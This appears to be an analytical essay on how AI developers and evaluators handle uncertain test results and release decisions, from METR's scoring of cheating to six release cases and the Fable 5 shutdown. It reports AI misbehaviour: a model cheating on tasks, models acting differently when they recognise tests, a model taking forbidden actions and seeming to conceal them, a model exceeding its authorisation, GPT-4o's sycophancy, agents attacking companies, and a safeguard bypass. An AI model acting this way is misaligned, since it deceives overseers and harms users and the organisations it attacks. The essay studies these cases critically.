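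The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure, METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. In ordinary working time, the estimates range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, and the widest interval extends to over five years.

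No scoring rule is clearly right. If a model steals the answer, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the task, though finding the hole in the test is itself a skill that matters for security. METR regarded none of the numbers as robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. METR also warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

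How cheating is scored sometimes makes hardly any difference to a result. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web searches, and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. The change was small because BrowseComp has so many questions. Scoring a few answers differently can matter more for a long time horizon, which depends on a handful of long tasks.

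Small numbers cause the same problem in experiments with people. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 6.6 per cent of the others. Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a fifth or nearly tripling it. A later analysis, not planned in advance, put the uplift at about 1.4 times, with an uncertainty interval that again included no effect.

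The trial is evidence against a very large effect, because the results would have clearly shown it if the model had enabled most novices to succeed, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none. If AI made a 6.6 per cent success rate 1.4 times as high, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. An official who could accept a 1.4-fold increase but not a 2.5-fold one can't tell from these results which is closer to the truth, and models have improved since the trial.

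### Models that recognise a test

More participants or more runs would narrow those intervals, but they wouldn't help if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Reported rates of such recognition are rising. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figures for earlier models were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

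To get these figures, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count towards the 43 per cent. At that level, the readings link the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. The awareness therefore seems to have influenced these tests, which is worse than the model merely noticing them. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

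The share of tests a model recognises strongly affects how far the results can understate its real rate of misbehaviour. A model might never misbehave when it recognises a test, and otherwise act exactly as it would in real use. If such a model recognised 43 per cent of tests, its real rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.75 times the measured rate, a gap that a safety margin could absorb. If it recognised 99 per cent, the real rate would be 100 times the measured rate. An average recognition rate can also hide the worst case, in which the model recognises exactly the scenarios that look most dangerous.

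How often a model says it suspects a test is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises one. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion less than its predecessor, but Anthropic reported that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, in a system card passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

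GPT-5.6 Sol cheated overtly, and OpenAI caught and reported other incidents of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. This reasoning comes close to a suspicion that any result would confirm. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle the matter, so it looks instead to evidence from deep access to a developer's internal systems.

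### When the tests run out

A test stops being informative once models score near the top, because a more capable model can't score much higher. Researchers call this saturation. The LessWrong forum commenter wunan describes an Anthropic system card in which all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Anthropic then has to rely more on its staff's judgment.

Anthropic surveyed employees who used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and cited their answers in arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey was little evidence either way. Few people had taken part, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even in a perfect survey, if 20 employees all said that a model couldn't replace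 a researcher, by the rule of three about one in seven of their colleagues could still disagree. That estimate also assumes that people form their opinions independently, which people who work in the same company do not.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic was probably right, but for reasons it hadn't given. Jervis distinguishes between wrong and unreasonable estimates, and by that distinction this is still a fault. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument dealt only with full automation and overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before then.

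Staff are not good at judging that speed-up either. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains. By the autumn, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their estimate had doubled in a few months.

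Counting output avoids the bias of people overrating their own productivity, but it introduces other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

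A controlled experiment would be better, but it has become difficult to run. METR randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. By February 2026, METR considered this method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI (METR 2026). The missing tasks are those on which AI helps most, so the experiment probably understates the gain from using it.

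### Has AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

This question matters because Anthropic has made a doubling one of its capability thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on research speed as in line with current trends, and the card for Opus 5.5 later that month reported no sustained doubling. On 5 November, METR published the results of eleven weeks inside the company. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, summarized the results as Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

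The two findings measure different things. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the definition in Anthropic's policy. A doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would at baseline. The company compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The definition also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

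METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses a simpler comparison. It takes an index of the combined benchmark scores of Anthropic's models and compares the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one. Using an average as the baseline will tend to give a higher ratio than using Anthropic's fastest earlier period. If growth in that period had been 20 per cent faster than the average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

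A system card also covers one released model, whereas METR looked at the whole company, including three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also reads the Opus 5.5 card as putting the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which is consistent with finding no doubling.

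UNN's wording overstates how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is about 80 per cent. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. An 80 per cent share would still easily count as a substantial part under Anthropic's policy.

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's early progress may have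 been unusually slow. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The developer and the evaluator had already disagreed about the summer's data. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Commercial pressure would push a developer to understate it. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, so interests can't explain the whole disagreement.

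In the Mythos 5.2 system card of 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day it changed its position, stating in a filing for its stock market flotation that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. That provision is sensible because benchmark scores reflect past research, and a company that waits for them will act late. But nobody outside Anthropic can check its forecasts, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the acceleration it expects from them.

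Anthropic also removed from METR's public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. This reason is plausible, but it also suits a company protecting its trade secrets. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

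For most decisions, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2. Someone who would want stronger safeguards at 2 should want most of them when the estimate is 1.9 and the true figure could easily be 2.8, unless the safeguards are very expensive. The distinction matters mainly because Anthropic wrote a single number into its policy.

### Do safety frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues fault the companies' frameworks as well as the tests. They reviewed five frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that the companies wrote as though they knew what their models could do. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that pose a risk of severe harm, Collman and colleagues insert "we assess to" before "pose". The difference matters in practice because OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a worrying result but gave it no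 way to find dangerous models that its tests had cleared.

Collman and colleagues' other main criticism is that developers guard against the dangers they can describe and assume that the remaining risk is small. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding calls for a wide range of risk estimates. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the balance it accepts between false alarms and misses, and the risk it is willing to leave in place. They believe that extinction-level disaster is very likely, but their criticism doesn't depend on this, as they point out.

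Developers answer that nobody yet knows how to set such numbers. In a comparison of 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and notes that the company preferred the flexibility of arguing each case to a fixed set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's point about missing failure rates supports the developers, as does the experience of xAI, which did publish numbers. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. The institute found that xAI had not connected these limits to any particular threat or safeguard, so they look exact but don't show how much risk remains.

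Anthropic's newer documents partly meet the criticism. In the August risk report, the company breaks its case into separate claims, grades many of them with terms such as "very unlikely", and admits that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The grades are still hard to use. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Whether a "low" risk justifies a restriction depends on whether the word means one in a thousand or one in a million. Collman and colleagues accept that any figure would be a guess and that people would attack it. Publishing one would at least show how much the company's assessment had changed.

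## Case records: developers deciding whether to release a model

Test results alone seldom determine whether a developer releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have described six release decisions from April 2025 to November 2026 in which the results were incomplete or conflicted with other evidence. The accounts are detailed enough to compare.

### GPT-4o: good metrics and uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

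OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the new version of its model. The standard behaviour tests looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of everyone else. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

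OpenAI's rules allowed the launch because only the safety evaluations could block a release, and those mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a vague feeling that something was wrong, and it relied on the metrics. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

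OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call". The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and to judge it in the A/B test. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it will score well when similar people rate it again. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source. Waiting would have done little harm, since users already had a working version. By Jervis's distinction, the decision was unreasonable as well as wrong, because OpenAI relied on good results without asking whether its tests could detect a fault it had already discussed.

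The company responded by promising to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. That rule would have prevented this mistake, but it may also block good updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and its account doesn't include how often testers had felt similar unease about an update that turned out to be fine. Without that number, nobody can tell how many good updates the rule would block.

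### Claude Opus 4: safeguards for an unconfirmed danger

A month later, Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such a weapon.

Anthropic's policy covered this situation. As the company explained at the launch, a model needed the stronger safeguards if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. The second condition requires the company to show that a model is safe before forgoing those safeguards. It also partly answers the complaint that developers treat a test score as the upper limit of a model's ability, since a model that scores just under the threshold doesn't pass.

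Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better still, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved only modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not come near the threshold. The rule therefore led to different decisions for the two new models, which shows that "cannot rule out" was not simply a formula for every release.

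Anthropic launched Opus 4 under the stronger standard while it was still evaluating whether the model needed it. Classifiers checked requests and answers for help with biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to run it without safeguards. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights.

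Under the wording of the rule, the company had little choice once it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, although it described its actions as a choice that its policy permitted. It did choose to prepare early. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards whether or not tests had shown a need for them, partly to learn to operate them before they became essential. Because the safeguards were ready, the unresolved question did not have to delay the launch.

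Anthropic reported no internal disagreement over the decision. It reserved the right to return to the lower standard if further tests cleared the model, but it seems to have kept relying on such safeguards. In April 2026 it still said they kept the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons very low.

### Claude Mythos Preview: withheld without a rule

That April assessment came in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic published a card for without releasing it for general sale. Working without human guidance in tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. This ability could help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

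No written commitment obliged Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it found under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low overall. The policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release a model it considered too dangerous for general use. The people in charge chose caution on their own judgement, and that choice does not bind them in future decisions.

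Anthropic first deployed the model internally. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) before staff could use it widely. The review went well, and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic later wrote that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and trust its monitoring too much. It also saw rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to conceal them, which are hard to find in a single day of review.

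Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to the model, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so the restricted release gave defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how quickly they can check, report and repair the flaws that such models find, which Anthropic said had become the bottleneck.

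In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* described this as the public getting access to a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards, and noted that those safeguards were already controversial. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the company developed the Fable models to release this level of capability more broadly.

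The company went from "not yet" to "ready" within seven days, which looks abrupt. The safeguards may have been almost finished when it wrote the first statement. It may also have settled for less than it had asked for. In its June announcement, the company called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones on Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. Accepting less precision would have let it release sooner without weakening the safeguards, but would have hindered users with legitimate work.

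### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to confirmation to release

OpenAI's decision on Astra, like Anthropic's on Opus 4, began with a danger the company could not rule out. Based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

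This time the doubt led OpenAI to pause some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* that by 18 August OpenAI had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to pause, because at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

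OpenAI stopped the training partly because of the evidence about Astra, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites rapid progress in the company's internal research and the incident in which its agents attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Astra had no part in the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have stopped the training over the evidence about Astra if the attack had not happened a few weeks earlier.

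After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and the company released it two days after the announcement.

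The evidence about the model's abilities had therefore become more alarming between the delay and the release, but the protection around the model had improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly strengthened safeguards against harmful cyber actions. It also calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, so the main restriction was on what users could get the model to do. The framework allows this, but the release then depended on OpenAI's judgement of safeguards that the company had strengthened within a few weeks.

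OpenAI has not withdrawn the designation, and it soon widened the model's use. According to the system card's change log, OpenAI (2026) added information on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to do damage than a model that responds only to prompts, so a risk assessment made for the first release may not hold for this use, even though the model is the same.

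### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault in the model itself

The day before that update, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The tests checked whether the model stayed within the scope and authority that users gave it and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

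Outside experts mostly approved of the decision, but they had little information. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

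The rule behind the decision is equally unclear. Baronchelli assumed that the model had failed to meet a safety threshold, but outsiders don't know what threshold OpenAI used or whether it set one before seeing the results. If the company chose the threshold afterwards, the decision could still be right, but other developers could learn very little from it about where to set their own.

OpenAI listened to its researchers here, though 17 months earlier it had overruled testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o. The two situations differ too much to credit the change to the promise it made in 2025. In 2026 the concerns were specific and supported by tests, and the company had just been through the Hugging Face attack. Halting the release was probably also less of a sacrifice than it looked, because customers could keep using the original Astra, which had gone on sale less than four weeks before.

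KTVU's list of the year's events, from the end of November, includes no later release. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the problem. If OpenAI does revive the model, a convincing case for release would therefore need new tests that OpenAI had not used in the repair.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic's chief executive published the essay on 30 November and also used it to disclose three delays at his company. News reports sometimes merged these delays.

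In the first case, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks to improve both, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

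In the second delay, which affected finished models, Anthropic had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for them. The third delay limited the use of one model inside the company while staff strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes both passages but applies the six-week figure to the latest model's release, whereas Scripps News treats the six weeks and the release pause as separate.

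Amodei did not say which models the pause in releases covered or when it began. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that same month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Either those two models had already met the standard for classifiers, or the pause covered other models. The existing models stayed on sale throughout.

Amodei insisted that no safety or security incident, and no credible suspicion of one, lay behind the pretraining delay in November. If so, the delay differs from Anthropic's earlier pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Outsiders can't verify Amodei's statement about the November delay, but Anthropic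 had announced 20 days earlier that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. That would have been reason enough for more caution even without an incident, though Amodei's paragraph on the delay doesn't mention the threshold.

He also did not cite a published rule that required the delay. Anthropic raised its standard and then held itself to the new one. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause development under certain conditions. By November it was delaying its work voluntarily. The delay shows that a developer may slow down without having promised to. It offers less assurance about January, because Anthropic set the standard and will also decide whether it has met it.

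Critics found this inadequate for different reasons. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a law that bans AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions Amodei's claim that the company's record supports its strategy. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

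### When doubt stops a release

Opus 4 was launched with safeguards and Astra was delayed, although the finding in both cases was "cannot rule out." The kind of danger doesn't obviously explain the difference, since a biological weapon could do at least as much damage as a cyberattack. A better explanation is whether the developer had suitable safeguards ready when the doubt arose.

| Model | Doubt or finding | Were suitable safeguards ready? | Decision |
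|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' vague unease | No, and no test for the fault | Released, withdrawn after four days |
| Claude Opus 4 | Might help novices make weapons | Yes | Released with the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finds and exploits unknown software flaws | Not for general release | Partners only, then a public model of its class after about two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Might be Critical, later confirmed | Not at first | Some training paused, released 27 days after the first warning |
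| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | None that OpenAI considered sufficient | Shelved |
| Anthropic's unreleased models | Safeguards below the company's standard | No | Release paused, pretraining of the next model delayed |

GPT-6.1 Astra is a special case because its fault is that the model goes beyond what the user asked for, even when the request is harmless. Classifiers that screen requests can block a user's request for an attack, but they are much less useful against this fault, so the developer has to retrain the model or watch everything it does. The GPT-4o update doesn't fit the pattern, since OpenAI released it without any safeguard against its fault. The company had not recognised that the fault was a safety issue.

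Six cases from two companies can't establish a general rule, but later cases could test the explanation. If it is right, developers that build safeguards a generation ahead should have far fewer delays, even with alarming test results, than developers that build them after the results arrive. A shorter delay could then reflect either better preparation or lower standards, and an outsider would need to examine the safeguards to know which.

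Published thresholds played a smaller part in these delays than the companies' frameworks would suggest. Astra was the only case in which a developer tied its delay to a stated capability threshold. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require it to, and the November delays followed from a standard it had just raised.

### What the delays cost

Neither company has published what any of these decisions cost it. Anthropic gave up little with Opus 4. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and wrongly blocked some legitimate requests, though vetted institutions could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and so went without general sales of it for about two months. Outsiders cannot measure Astra's delay because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Both companies could sell their earlier models in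 the meantime, so their losses were the extra income from a better product and some of their lead.

The lead may be worth more than the sales, since Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the time to move more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. The reassignment is probably more reliable evidence of a real sacrifice than the delay, because a company can announce a delay to a schedule that nobody else has seen, but moving that many specialists slows other work whatever the schedule was.

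Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had listed only 11 days earlier and had since fallen in value from about $2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. But it counts against the common claim that shareholders make any voluntary delay impossible. A longer delay, or one during which a rival took the lead, would test shareholders' tolerance more.

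### Which decisions become public

Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and they choose what to publish. A developer looks responsible when it holds back a model and reckless when it releases one over the objections of its staff, so it has reason to announce the first kind of decision and keep quiet about the second unless something goes wrong in public.

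The GPT-4o update is the only one of the six cases in which a company admitted to overruling its testers' doubts, and it did so after a fault that ordinary users could see within days. If the testers' doubts had been about a subtler problem, OpenAI would have had no occasion to write a post-mortem, and outsiders would probably never have heard of those doubts. The ratio of five cautious decisions to one careless one is therefore almost no evidence of how often developers are careful.

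Even serious events can stay private for months. In September 2026, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Precautions can go unreported too. The public learned of Anthropic's limits on the internal use of one model from a sentence in an essay, and still doesn't know which model it was.

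A fairer sample would need records that a company makes before it knows how a release will turn out. They would list every objection staff raised and what happened to it, and the company would later add whether the objection proved right. Regulators or evaluators with access to these records could count the objections the company overruled without harm as well as those that proved right.

### Prudence, or a way to keep shipping

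On the more favourable of two readings, precautionary activation applies the threshold rule, with the developer accepting a small burden to guard against a large loss that may never come. Anthropic's early preparation for Opus 4 fits this reading well, because it began the work before it had any evidence about that particular model.

On a sceptical reading, "We cannot rule it out" lets a developer start selling a model before finishing the investigation, even though it sounds like a reason to stop. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model. A company under commercial pressure would find such a procedure attractive whether or not it cared about the danger.

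The Mythos Preview card gives some support to this suspicion. In it, Anthropic wrote that when it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing". This is a sensible way to save effort if the safeguards work, but it makes the decision depend entirely on them, and the company has said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Before launching Opus 4, it found and fixed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks by paying people to report ways round the model's classifiers and through other adversarial testing.

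How effective the safeguards must be depends on the probability of danger, which the developer declined to specify. In the invented case from the discussion of theory, withholding the model means a loss of 1 unit, the harm would be a loss of 100, and using the safeguards means a loss of 0.2. Release with safeguards is better than withholding only if the expected harm that gets past them is below 0.8. At a 1.3 per cent chance of danger, the safeguards need to prevent about 40 per cent of the harm. At 10 per cent they need to prevent 92 per cent, and if the danger is certain, 99.2 per cent.

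Safeguards that are ample for an unconfirmed danger may therefore be inadequate for a confirmed one, which is the main reason to keep testing after activation. OpenAI kept testing Astra and reached a firm conclusion 25 days after its first warning. The last figure is too strict for Astra, because reaching the Critical level doesn't make harm certain. Still, once OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets", the safeguards had to satisfy a higher standard than they would have in early August. The company released the model two days after announcing the change.

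The two readings also predict different behaviour when safeguards are missing. A developer that uses precautionary activation only to keep shipping should judge its safeguards adequate whenever it has a model to sell. The decisions on Mythos Preview and the paused releases of November count against that view of Anthropic, and the August delay counts against it for OpenAI. But all these delays were short or partial, and neither company has so far had to give up a valuable model permanently because its safeguards never became adequate.

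## Case records: two government decisions on disputed or outdated information

Governments also make decisions based on poor information, and they have powers that developers lack. Journalists have reconstructed two US government decisions from 2026 in unusual detail, though they relied mostly on unnamed officials and company sources. In June, the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market over a report that the company disputed. In February, American forces destroyed a school in Iran that a military database still listed as an enemy facility.

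### The Fable 5 shutdown, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Over the previous month, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the launch came a week after an executive order on the security of advanced AI, and officials had made clear that Fable would be the first test case. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that Anthropic welcomed the order but launched before the review process was in place.

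Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to prompt Fable to identify flaws in software, which its safeguards should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was handling the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass that day and added that other developers' models worried him too.

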